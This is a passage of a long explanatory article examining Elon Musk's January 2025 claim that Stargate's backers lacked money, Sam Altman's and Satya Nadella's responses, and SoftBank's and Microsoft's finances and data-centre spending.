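# Elon Musk's and Satya Nadella's remarks on Stargate's financing, January 2025

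## What was announced and what Musk and Altman said

Stargate is a company that four investors set up to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They announced it on 21 January 2025, the first full day of Donald Trump's second term as president, with a planned investment of $500 billion. That night Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and by then an adviser to Trump, wrote on his social network X that the backers did not have the money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that Musk was wrong. When CNBC asked Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, about the dispute, he vouched only for his own company's $80 billion. Much of the disagreement is about whether "having" the money for a project of this size means holding it as cash, having a contract for it, or being able to raise it.

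### The partners and the promise

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, lists four "initial equity funders": SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that Masayoshi Son founded and runs; OpenAI; Oracle, a database and cloud computing company; and MGX, an investment firm that the government of Abu Dhabi created in 2024. SoftBank took financial responsibility for the venture, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners but are not listed as equity funders, so Microsoft's wealth does not directly affect whether the venture could pay its bills.

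The $500 billion was a figure for capital expenditure, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. OpenAI and SoftBank did not say how much of it would come from equity and how much from debt. Equity is money that owners put into a company, and debt is money that lenders provide on fixed terms. The company must repay lenders before owners receive anything, so owners bear the first losses.

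Within days, Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project*, a story from the news agency AFP, relayed a report by the technology outlet The Information that cited Altman's remarks to colleagues. According to that report, SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to commit $19 billion and own 40% of the venture. Oracle and MGX would add about $7 billion apiece, and the rest would come from limited partners (outside investors with no say in management) and debt. The four contributions add up to about $52 billion, a little over half of the first $100 billion and about a tenth of the full $500 billion. Nolan (2025), in *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk after he publicly trashed*, wrote that SoftBank and OpenAI had reportedly "committed" $19 billion each, a stronger claim than AFP's "plan to commit".

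OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", and then added, "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." The first sentence states an aim, which the partners could miss without breaking their word. The second is a firmer commitment to start immediately, but it sets no date by which the $100 billion would be spent. The partners also wrote that they were still finalising "definitive agreements" as they looked for further sites. In *Stargate AI-1*, the blogger thezvi wrote at the time that "Intends is not a strong word" and took the wording as a sign that the partners still had to raise the money.

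Trump presented the $500 billion as a minimum rather than an intention. *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), the White House transcript reproduced by The American Presidency Project, records him introducing a company that "will invest $500 billion at least". Son, speaking a few minutes later, called $500 billion a "goal" to reach within four years. The same day, the Associated Press treated it as a maximum, reporting "up to $500 billion" in PBS's *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (2025). OpenAI later used firmer language. Its *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* refers to "the commitment we announced at the White House in January" and ties it to 10 gigawatts (10 billion watts) of data-centre capacity. The January text contains neither the word "commitment" nor any figure in gigawatts.

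It was also unclear how much of the money was new. Son had promised Trump $100 billion of American investment in December 2024, and he told the White House audience that Trump had urged him to raise it to $200 billion. Trump counted Stargate as an addition to the December pledge, but *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025), a Bloomberg story published by Data Center Knowledge, reported that Stargate would probably draw on the same money.

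The federal government contributed no money to Stargate. On 21 January, Trump offered to help the companies get permission to build, through emergency declarations that would let them generate electricity at their own sites. Two days later he told reporters, "The government is not putting up anything."

### The exchange on X

Musk answered OpenAI's announcement on X shortly before midnight, Washington time, on Tuesday 21 January. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote. Just before 1 a.m. on Wednesday, by Quartz's timing, he added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

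Musk's first claim covers all the backers and gives no number. It is hard to prove or disprove because he did not say whether he meant the first $100 billion or the full $500 billion. His second claim puts an upper limit on what one company, SoftBank, had secured. "Secured" could mean cash that SoftBank had set aside for the project or money that investors and lenders had signed for, and neither is the same as the total in SoftBank's bank accounts. Bloomberg noted that Musk had used the same word in 2018, when he posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud over that post, and he settled by paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship of Tesla.

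Altman replied on Wednesday morning. He first called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", then said the figure for SoftBank was "wrong, as you surely know." CNBC's account, in NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*, shows that this reply was to the SoftBank post, so Altman was denying that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. He did not write that the venture had $500 billion or $100 billion, and he gave no figure of his own.

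Altman asked Musk, "want to come visit the first site already under way?", according to The Hill's *Trump spokesperson pushes back on Musk Stargate criticism*. The site was real. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, had said at the White House that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up in Abilene, Texas. But the construction was evidence only that somebody was paying for that site, not that the other several hundred billion dollars were available. thezvi likewise wrote that the Texas site proved nothing either way about SoftBank's funds.

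Altman closed by implying that Musk was putting his companies before the country. He wrote that the project was "great for the country" and that he realised "what is great for the country isn't always what's optimal for your companies". He hoped that "in your new role" Musk would mostly put America (written as a flag emoji) first.

SoftBank declined to comment to CNBC, and OpenAI and Oracle did not immediately respond. An unnamed person familiar with the project told CNBC that Musk's post about SoftBank was "far off base", but also gave no figure. Altman told OpenAI staff to "simply ignore" the criticism, according to a Washington Post report cited in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

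The posts that followed were personal and added nothing about SoftBank's money. Musk called Altman a liar and "Swindly Sam". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grudge With Sam Altman Is Sparking Conflict in Trump World* describes how he also attacked Altman for having once criticised Trump. Altman wrote that Musk was not "a nice person or treating us fairly" but deserved respect, and suggested in another post that "just one more mean tweet" might help Musk to love himself.

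### What each man stood to gain

Musk had reasons to want Stargate to look weak. He owned a direct competitor, xAI, which had raised $6 billion in December 2024 at a valuation of $50 billion and was expanding its supercomputer in Memphis. He was also suing OpenAI, which he had helped found as a nonprofit in 2015 and left in 2018. OpenAI says he left after the other founders refused to give him control. He first sued in early 2024, alleging that OpenAI had departed from its founding principles, then withdrew the case and filed again that August.

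Musk's attack was stranger because he ran the new Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that he had a White House office and email address, and remarked how unusual it was for such an official to dispute the president's flagship announcement. His role gave him something to lose by speaking, but also access through which he might have heard something. Not all of the backers were his enemies. His first post also applied to Oracle, and Oracle's Ellison was an old friend, an investor in X and a former director of Tesla.

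Altman's interest was at least as direct. The data centres were for OpenAI, which was to own a large share of the company building them. If the partners still had to raise most of the money, public confidence was useful to them, because investors and lenders are slower to join a project they think others doubt. thezvi presumed that SoftBank expected the announcement to help it raise the funds. Altman also needed Trump's goodwill. On 22 January, the day he answered Musk, he posted that watching the president more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him".

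An interest of this kind is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute the claim. A competitor may follow a rival's fundraising more closely than a neutral observer, and a beneficiary may know the contracts better than an outsider. Even if Altman was right that Musk was putting his companies before the country, Musk could still have been right that SoftBank had less than $10 billion secured. Likewise, Altman's need for investors does not make his denial false.

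### The response in Washington

The White House first responded through its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, who told Fox News on Wednesday that Americans should take the word of Trump and "those CEOs", and that "these investments are coming". She cited at least 100,000 jobs but, in the remarks that The Hill and Bloomberg quoted, did not explain where the money would come from. She was asking for a lot of trust. Bloomberg noted that Trump had promoted several corporate spending promises in his first term that came to little, including a vast Foxconn factory campus in Wisconsin.

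Trump was less certain than his spokeswoman. In the Oval Office on Thursday 23 January, after he signed a set of executive orders, a reporter asked him whether Musk was right that the backers lacked the money. "I don't know if they do," he replied, according to the White House transcript, *remarks by President Trump at Executive Order Signing* (2025). "They're very rich people, so I hope they do." Two days earlier, he had said that the company "will invest" at least $500 billion.

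Another reporter asked Trump whether the criticism bothered him. "No, it doesn't," he said. "He hates one of the people in the deal." Trump added that he had "certain hatreds of people too". News reports inferred that the person in the deal was Altman. The notes to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025) support this, naming Altman among the people Trump referred to.

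The anger came from people around Trump. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting, an anonymous Trump ally said that Musk had abused his closeness to the president, and complained that Trump had no leverage over him. A second anonymous source, a Republican close to the White House, said that Trump's staff was "furious". thezvi attributed that word to Trump himself, which does not fit what Trump said on camera. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser already at odds with Musk, criticized him on the record, telling Politico that Musk had "brought in his own personal vendetta" and that the White House chief of staff should "sit him down".

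Nearly all of these reactions concern Musk's motives or manners. Trump attributed the criticism to Musk's hating Altman, which may well explain why Musk posted at midnight. It has no bearing on how much money SoftBank had lined up, which Trump said he did not know.

### Musk's "good authority"

Musk did not name a source for his figure, and CNBC, Bloomberg, AFP and Quartz reported his post without identifying one. He had access to people who might have known something, which makes a well-placed informant plausible but doesn't identify one. KRDO reported that Musk said he was in the Oval Office on the day of the announcement while Trump signed a pardon. He had also recently raised billions of dollars for his own AI company.

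The source of Musk's information about SoftBank remains unknown. No evidence identifying it has emerged from the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerned the company's conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days, according to a Reuters summary, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Emirates 24/7, 2026). *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol, 2026) mentions a "Stargate cameo" in an account of his time on the stand. If the source is on record, it is most likely in the full transcripts or exhibits.

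Musk had accused Stargate's backers of announcing money they did not have. At the trial, he conceded under oath that he had contributed roughly $38 million of the $1 billion he pledged to OpenAI at its founding.

After their courtroom testimony, neither Musk's word nor Altman's is enough to settle the matter. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes OpenAI's lawyer producing documents that contradicted Musk's testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman, under questioning by Musk's side, agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it ruled on claims over OpenAI's conversion, not on a post about SoftBank. The $10 billion figure therefore rests only on Musk's word, and SoftBank's published accounts are a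 better way to check it.

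## Whether SoftBank and its partners had the money

SoftBank published its accounts for the end of 2024 on 12 February 2025, three weeks after Musk's post. Whether they support him depends on what "having the money" means. It could mean that a company holds cash, has committed money that a contract obliges somebody to provide, can raise money by borrowing or selling what it owns, or intends to raise money but doesn't yet know from whom.

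Musk's word "secured" best fits committed money, but some readers took him to mean something broader. SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025) paraphrased his post as a claim that SoftBank lacked the funds to cover the project's budget. Readers can check the claims about cash and capacity against SoftBank's accounts, but the accounts contain little about commitments to Stargate.

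### SoftBank's cash

SoftBank reported a "cash position" of ¥5.0 trillion at 31 December 2024. That is about $32 billion, more than three times Musk's figure. All conversions here use that day's rate of ¥158.18 to the dollar. But SoftBank's cash position, as defined in its slides for investors, includes loans it had arranged but not yet drawn, as well as cash, short-term investments and bonds (SoftBank Group, 2025).

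Those undrawn loans came to about $10.7 billion, of which roughly $5.7 billion was a bank credit line and $5 billion was part of a margin loan, a loan secured on SoftBank's shares in Arm. SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q3 FY2024* (2025) records that the company raised the margin loan's limit from $8.5 billion to $13.5 billion in December 2024 and had not drawn the extra $5 billion. The ¥5.0 trillion already includes that $5 billion. Without the undrawn loans, SoftBank had about $21 billion in cash and investments that it could sell quickly.

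The strictest measure is cash alone. SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025) lists ¥1.52 trillion, or about $9.6 billion, at the parent company. The whole group held about three times as much, but much of that was in subsidiaries such as its Japanese telecoms business and an online bank. The parent's cash was slightly under $10 billion, rather than "well under" as Musk wrote, and no evidence connects this figure to his post.

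SoftBank also had other uses for its money:

- Its policy was to keep enough to repay two years of maturing bonds, which came to ¥2.1 trillion, or $13.3 billion.
- It owed $7.9 billion in two instalments, due in February and August 2025, for Arm shares that it had bought from its own Vision Fund, an investment fund with outside investors.
- It had authorised share buybacks of which about $1.9 billion remained.
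- It spent $1.5 billion on OpenAI shares in January.

Subtracting all of these from the $32 billion leaves about $7 billion. This is the calculation most favourable to Musk, and it is too harsh on SoftBank. The bond reserve is a rule SoftBank set for itself, and it was replacing old bonds with new ones. In the last nine months of 2024 it issued ¥1 trillion of domestic bonds and redeemed ¥450 billion. It could also expect some money back from its funds and from selling assets.

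On a conference call on 12 February, an analyst made a similar calculation and estimated that SoftBank's cash position could fall to about ¥3 trillion within six months (SoftBank Group, *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025). Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, replied that the analyst's figures differed somewhat from the actual ones, and that SoftBank did not intend to keep ¥5 trillion anyway. The cash position had fallen to ¥3.4 trillion by the end of March, according to Goto's *CFO Message* (2025).

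### What it could borrow

SoftBank is an investment company, so its main resource is the shares it owns. It valued them at ¥29.3 trillion ($185 billion) after subtracting its debts. At the end of 2024, its net debt (borrowings minus cash) was 12.9% of the value of its holdings. SoftBank's policy was to keep this loan-to-value ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency.

These figures imply that SoftBank had holdings of about ¥33.6 trillion and net debt of about ¥4.3 trillion. It could have spent roughly another ¥5.4 trillion, or $34 billion, on new assets before its net debt reached 25% of its holdings, assuming the new assets kept their value. The $34 billion includes any cash it already had, because spending cash raises net debt just as borrowing does.

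One weakness of the estimate is that the ratio excludes loans secured on shares SoftBank owns. The company subtracts these loans from both its debt and the value of the shares. One analyst on the call suggested to Goto that SoftBank could therefore borrow the maximum against its Arm shares without changing the ratio. Goto answered only that the company had its policy and its own way of calculating.

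The other weakness is that SoftBank's net assets depended heavily on Arm's share price. Between 31 December and 11 February, a rise in that price added ¥5.0 trillion to them, and a fall could have removed as much. SoftBank also could not easily turn all its Arm shares into cash. It owned 90% of the company, so only 10% traded publicly, and Goto acknowledged that this might limit further loans. A lender that had to seize and sell a large block of the shares would struggle to find buyers.

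Even so, SoftBank could plainly have found $10 billion, and Musk was wrong if he meant that it could not. It is harder to say how much of the money it could raise would go to Stargate, because SoftBank was also considering a much larger investment in OpenAI itself. Bloomberg's analysts thought this might take $15 billion to $25 billion.

### What the partners had committed

Musk's claim is strongest if "secured" meant committed, because the contributions the press reported were only planned. The original report of the $19 billion figure, Mascarenhas and Efrati's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*, said only that SoftBank and OpenAI "will each commit" the money. A day later, according to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times put the figure at about $15 billion each, with the rest to come from existing investors and debt.

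The Financial Times also quoted a source who said the backers "haven't figured out the financing, they don't have the money committed," according to Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump's $500 Billion AI Project 'Stargate' Is Designed to Benefit*. A second source said there was "a real intent to do this" but that the details were missing. Gizmodo noted that this was close to what Musk had written two days earlier. Both sources were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether they support Musk's claim independently or whether he had spoken to the same people.

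Accounts differ on how much Oracle and MGX would contribute. AFP's version of The Information's report says about $7 billion each, but Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate* cites the same report for "a combined $7bn". The reported 40% stakes don't settle which is right, because SoftBank's $19 billion would be 37% of the total if Oracle and MGX gave $7 billion each and 42% if they gave $7 billion together. However, Gizmodo gives $7 billion as MGX's contribution alone, which would leave nothing for Oracle under the combined figure. Seven billion each is therefore more likely, which would bring the four partners' total to $52 billion rather than $45 billion.

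OpenAI was less able than SoftBank to fund its $19 billion share from cash. Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had raised only around $20 billion in total, some of it in cloud computing credits, and was thought to be losing money. It would have to sell more equity or borrow to pay its share.

Goto's answers on 12 February are the best evidence about commitments, because they are on the record and come from the man responsible for the financing. He told analysts that the partners' equity contributions were "still under discussion". If the partners had not agreed on their shares, a contract is unlikely to have fixed SoftBank's payment three weeks earlier. When an analyst asked whether the $500 billion was nearly a commitment by SoftBank, Goto replied, "The $500 billion is a plan," and added that, as with any plan, the partners might not fully achieve it.

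At a briefing the same day, a television reporter asked Goto about Musk's claim that SoftBank could not raise such a sum. According to the *Q3 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Goto said an emotional response would do no good and people should wait and see. He did not say that SoftBank had secured $10 billion or any other amount. He told reporters that Stargate had "not been fully started yet" and that he hoped to begin the first project by the end of March. In January the partners had promised to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately".

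### How project finance works

Goto's main answer to the doubts was that SoftBank planned to fund Stargate through project finance and had never planned to pay for it out of its own assets. Companies have long used project finance for pipelines and power stations. The owners set up a separate company for each site, and that company signs up a customer. Lenders then decide how much to lend based on the income the company can expect. Once the site is running, its income repays the loans.

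The lenders do not all take the same risk. The Edge Malaysia's *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push* (2025), a Bloomberg story, described one possible division for Stargate:

- 70% would be senior debt, which the project repays first and which therefore pays the lowest interest.
- 20% would be mezzanine debt (loans that rank behind the senior debt) and preferred equity (shares that rank ahead of ordinary ones).
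- 10% would be ordinary equity from the owners.

Suppose a $10 billion data centre with this structure fails and sells for $8 billion. The senior lenders recover all of their $7 billion, the middle-layer lenders recover $1 billion of their $2 billion, and the owners lose their whole $1 billion. The loans are non-recourse, so the lenders cannot pursue the owners for the missing $1 billion. SoftBank could lose no more on each site than the equity it had put in.

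If equity made up 10% of Stargate's first $100 billion, the four owners would together provide $10 billion, and SoftBank's reported 40% share of that would be $4 billion. SoftBank could therefore have had "well under $10B" set aside, as Musk wrote, and still have covered its part of the first phase, provided that lenders and other investors supplied the remaining $90 billion. Sharon Chen, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, similarly estimated that SoftBank might need less than $5 billion.

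The full $500 billion would need $50 billion of equity, including $20 billion from SoftBank. SoftBank's share would be twice Musk's figure, but the company would pay it over four years and had room for it under its own debt ceiling. The share is also close to the $19 billion that Altman reportedly mentioned to colleagues. The reported contributions may therefore have been the partners' equity for the whole programme, although the press tended to assume they were half of the first $100 billion.

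These results depend heavily on the 10% equity figure. Goto gave 10% to 20% as an example, and said that equity in projects at SoftBank's American energy business ranged from single-digit percentages to the twenties. The table shows what SoftBank would owe at different equity levels if it kept a 40% share.

| Owners' equity as a share of cost | SoftBank's part of the first $100 billion | SoftBank's part of the full $500 billion |
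|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| One third | $13 billion | $67 billion |

If equity covers more than 25% of the cost, SoftBank needs more than $10 billion for the first phase alone. Even at 20%, its share of the full programme is more than the $34 billion it could have invested at the end of 2024 without exceeding its debt ceiling.

### Whether lenders would provide the rest

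With project finance, SoftBank would have to raise less money itself, but others would have to lend more. At 10% equity, the partners would need $450 billion from lenders and other investors over four years, or more than $110 billion a year. That is almost a third of the whole project finance market, which Goto put at $350 billion to $380 billion a year in 2022 and 2023.

Lenders would also have to believe that Stargate would earn enough to repay them. A pipeline usually has customers on contracts lasting years, and lenders know roughly what oil companies earn. Stargate's customer was to be OpenAI, which was losing money. Bloomberg wrote that cash from AI services remained "hypothetical", and that few if any data centres relied on so much debt. The collateral was doubtful too, because the chips in a failed site might be out of date by the time a lender took it over. DeepSeek, a Chinese company,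 had just released a cheap and capable AI model, which made it harder to predict what anyone would pay for computing power.

A long contract that obliged OpenAI to pay whether or not it used the data centres would have made borrowing easier, though only as far as lenders trusted OpenAI to pay. An analyst asked Goto whether the partners planned such a guarantee, and whether they would need more equity without one. Goto said it was too early to discuss the contract, but that SoftBank would slow the project down if lenders held back. That is a sensible policy for SoftBank's shareholders, but it means that nobody had promised to cover any shortfall in the $90 billion.

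### The site in Abilene

Work on the Abilene site that Altman invited Musk to visit had started without Stargate. Construction began in June 2024, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked for the site's developer, Crusoe. In October, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for the first two buildings, and called the deal "fully funded". None of the three companies was among Stargate's four equity funders.

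The deal shows that investors would pay for a data centre of this kind, which gives some support to SoftBank's plan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) mentions a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase. If the loan was part of the $3.4 billion, lenders supplied about two thirds of the money and the owners one third. But the data centre had an unusually safe customer, one of the 100 largest American companies, which had already leased the whole site for the long term. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl* noted earlier reports that this customer was Oracle. SoftBank hoped to borrow a larger share of the cost, even though its customer was financially weaker.

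The site's $3.4 billion is less than 1% of the promised $500 billion, and Crusoe's announcement does not mention buying the chips, which Goto expected to be the most expensive part of Stargate. *Tech Leaders Pledge Up to $500 Billion in AI Investment in U.S*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima, cites sources who said that the first $100 billion included projects the companies had begun under President Biden. When a reporter asked Goto in February whether SoftBank had already arranged project finance for the Texas data centre, he replied that the partners had not finalised their sites.

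SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, had been tracking Abilene for months before the announcement. Two days after it, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) judged in the firm's analysis, *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, that Musk and Altman were "both right to some extent". The site was under construction, as Altman said, but only the first phase was certain, and it accounted for only part of the $100 billion. They also wrote that SoftBank "doesn't have anywhere close to the money required for the cluster". That is fair if SoftBank had to buy the buildings and chips itself, but under the plan Goto described three weeks later, lenders would pay for most of them.

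## What Nadella meant by "I'm good for my $80 billion"

SoftBank would not say how much it had raised for Stargate. Satya Nadella did give a figure, $80 billion, but it was for Microsoft. Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC interviewed him on Wednesday 22 January 2025 in Davos, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting, after Musk had written that Stargate's backers did not have the money.

### The interview and the posts that followed

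In *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’*, Pringle (2025) reports that Sorkin asked whether Microsoft would invest in Stargate directly, as well as indirectly through its work with OpenAI. Without answering yes or no, Nadella said Microsoft was investing "$80 billion in capital each year" and added, "I'm not particularly in the details of what they're investing."

Asked about Musk's claim, Nadella replied, "Look, all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion." GeekWire described him as speaking "with a sly grin and a chuckle". He added, "I'm going to spend $80 billion building out Azure", Microsoft's cloud computing service. He said customers could count on Microsoft to offer OpenAI's models and others everywhere in the world.

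On Thursday Musk reposted a clip of the interview and wrote, "On the other hand, Satya definitely does have the money." The phrase "on the other hand" made his compliment to Nadella another attack on Stargate. Nadella replied with a laughing emoji and, in the text NDTV (2025) reproduced, wrote that "all this money is not about hyping AI" but about "building useful things for the real world". He neither accepted nor disputed Musk's comparison.

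### What the $80 billion was for

Microsoft had published the figure on 3 January, more than two weeks before the partners announced Stargate. In *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote that the company was "on track to invest approximately $80 billion" in fiscal 2025 to build data centres for training AI models and running AI and cloud applications around the world. Microsoft planned to spend more than half of the money in the United States.

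Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so the plan included a lot of work that Microsoft had already done, as Techzine's *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters* pointed out. Nearly seven months of the fiscal year had passed when Nadella spoke in Davos. His "each year" was also less precise than Smith's statement, which covered only fiscal 2025.

Some people on social media thought Nadella meant that Microsoft was putting $80 billion into Stargate. Kevin Okemwa made a similar mistake in Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella weighs in on the $500 billion Stargate project*, writing that Microsoft invests $80 billion a year in OpenAI. GeekWire corrected the claim about Stargate within days, after checking with someone who had direct knowledge of the matter.

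Nadella's next sentence also rules out a contribution to Stargate, because it was about spending on Azure, which belongs to Microsoft. Microsoft was one of Stargate's technology partners, not one of its four equity funders. An $80 billion contribution would also have exceeded the $52 billion that those four reportedly planned to provide together.

### Microsoft's position that week

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which gives it the first chance to supply any new computing capacity OpenAI needs. If Microsoft declines, OpenAI may buy the capacity elsewhere, according to heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily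 for research and training of models".

Microsoft kept a good deal under the contract, which ran to 2030:

- OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, stayed exclusive to Azure.
- Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as its Copilot assistant.
- The two companies continued to share revenue with each other.

OpenAI had also recently made a "new, large Azure commitment", though Microsoft did not say how large. Under a later amended agreement, Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

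These terms gave Microsoft mixed interests in Stargate. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, so it would gain if Stargate supplied OpenAI with more computing power, even though it had not pledged any of the venture's equity. But it also sold cloud services to OpenAI and might lose some of that business to the new data centres. It would probably keep more of it if Stargate fell short.

In Davos, Nadella promised to go on "serving" OpenAI's models, which means running them for customers, a business Microsoft had kept. He did not mention training. OpenAI could now build its own capacity, mainly for that purpose.

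### Three readings of the remark

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same sentence. According to Windows Report's *Satya Nadella Takes a Jab at Trump’s Stargate AI Megaproject Amid Controversy*, Nadella had "questioned Stargate's feasibility" and echoed Musk. Windows Central's headline described him as "seemingly dismissing" Musk's concerns. Nothing he said supports either version, because he did not say whether the backers had the money.

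Nadella may have been expressing doubt about Stargate's financing. Sorkin had asked whether others could pay, and Nadella answered that he could, with a "my" that invites a contrast. He could easily have said instead that he expected SoftBank to raise the money. His post about "hyping AI" might also be a dig at Stargate, but it answered a comment about Microsoft's money, and a complaint about hype concerns what money is for, not whether anybody has it. He also told CNBC that OpenAI was "a critical partnership" and said, "We love it, it's working." Those remarks are no evidence about SoftBank's finances, but they make a deliberate public attack on OpenAI's biggest project less likely.

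Reading the line as a refusal to comment fits more of what Nadella said. Before answering Musk's claim, he had already told Sorkin that he was not in the details of the others' investment. With "All I know is" and "That's what I know," he limited his answer to his own company. The head of a listed company also has good reason not to vouch for the finances of businesses he doesn't run. But he went on to talk about Azure, which a refusal to comment didn't require.

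Nadella's remark can be read as an advertisement for Azure. Microsoft had just given up its exclusive position, and customers might have wondered whether Azure would still offer OpenAI's models. Nadella told them it would. He also said in the interview that having the leading model exclusively on Azure was "a great advantage to us". But this reading does not explain the phrase "good for", which makes sense only as a reply to a question about who could pay.

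Nadella was most likely declining to discuss the backers' money and using the rest of his answer to promote Azure. He may have had private doubts, but the evidence for them is mostly his tone. The remark gave Musk little support, because Nadella had said he did not know the details.

### A yearly budget and a four-year target

At $80 billion a year, Microsoft would spend $320 billion in four years, or 64% of Stargate's $500 billion. The gap is wider in US spending alone, because Stargate planned to spend all of its money in the United States and Microsoft planned to spend a little over half of its money there. Microsoft had also announced spending for only one of the four years.

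Smith's figure was also a forecast. The phrase "on track to invest approximately" did not commit Microsoft to the spending, and the company could have cut its budget. But it did not need new investors to carry out the plan. In fiscal 2025 it made an operating profit of $128.5 billion, and it ended the year with $94.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026). Musk was right that Nadella had the money, even if only cash and short-term investments count.

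Stargate had no income comparable to Microsoft's, and its partners still had to raise most of its budget. Microsoft also depended far less than Stargate on OpenAI, which was to be Stargate's only customer. Microsoft (2026) told investors that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced AI models.

### What Microsoft went on to spend

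The capital expenditure in Microsoft's four quarterly reports for fiscal 2025 adds up to about $88 billion, 10% more than Smith's figure. The two are not exactly comparable, because the $88 billion includes spending on things other than AI data centres. In fiscal 2026 capital expenditure rose to $145.3 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

| Year to 30 June | Capital expenditure | Operating profit | Cash and short-term investments at year end |
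|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $88 billion | $128.5 billion | $94.6 billion |
| 2026 | $145.3 billion | $155.2 billion | $76.8 billion |

Microsoft paid for most of this spending out of its own income. Its free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after paying for buildings and equipment, was $67.0 billion in fiscal 2026. The company returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in the same year.

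Some of the capital expenditure is closer to borrowing, however. When Microsoft leases a data centre for long enough that the lease resembles a purchase, it counts the full value as capital expenditure at the start but pays the rent over many years. These finance leases made up $7.4 billion of the $45.2 billion it reported for July to September 2026.

Lease accounting also affects Microsoft's latest forecasts. In July 2026 the company cut its capital expenditure forecast for the calendar year from $190 billion to $175 billion, but Fortune (2026) noted that actual spending had not changed. Microsoft had raised its estimate of how long its buildings would last from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease that would have covered a building's whole life under the old estimate covers only 60% of it under the new one. More of Microsoft's future leases would therefore count as ordinary rent, which is excluded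 from capital expenditure.

On 28 October Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). This time she lowered it because outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late. She expected Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion between October and December, and to spend faster in the first half of 2027.

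Microsoft's capital expenditure came to about $279 billion between July 2024, when fiscal 2025 began, and September 2026. If it spends the $50 billion that Hood forecast for the last quarter of 2026, it will pass $320 billion in two and a half years, a total that would take four years at $80 billion a year.

Hood expected free cash flow to remain positive through June 2027. But she also said, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft would "access additional sources of funding" when the terms were attractive. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion, and it spent $39.4 billion of that on property and equipment.

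## How the $500 billion figure was doubted, and what became of it

Microsoft reports its capital expenditure every quarter, so anyone can check its spending against Nadella's $80 billion. Stargate publishes no accounts, so anyone tracking its $500 billion has to piece together press reports, satellite images and the finances of the companies that now build for OpenAI.

### Musk's part in the early doubts

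Within weeks, reporters had put Musk's doubts about the funding to Nadella, Trump and Goto, and none of them gave a figure for what the backers had raised. Musk's claim also became broader as people repeated it. For example, a post by Jamie Bernardi, quoted in thezvi's round-up of reactions, reads "Musk says 100bn not yet raised", although the only figure Musk gave was for SoftBank.

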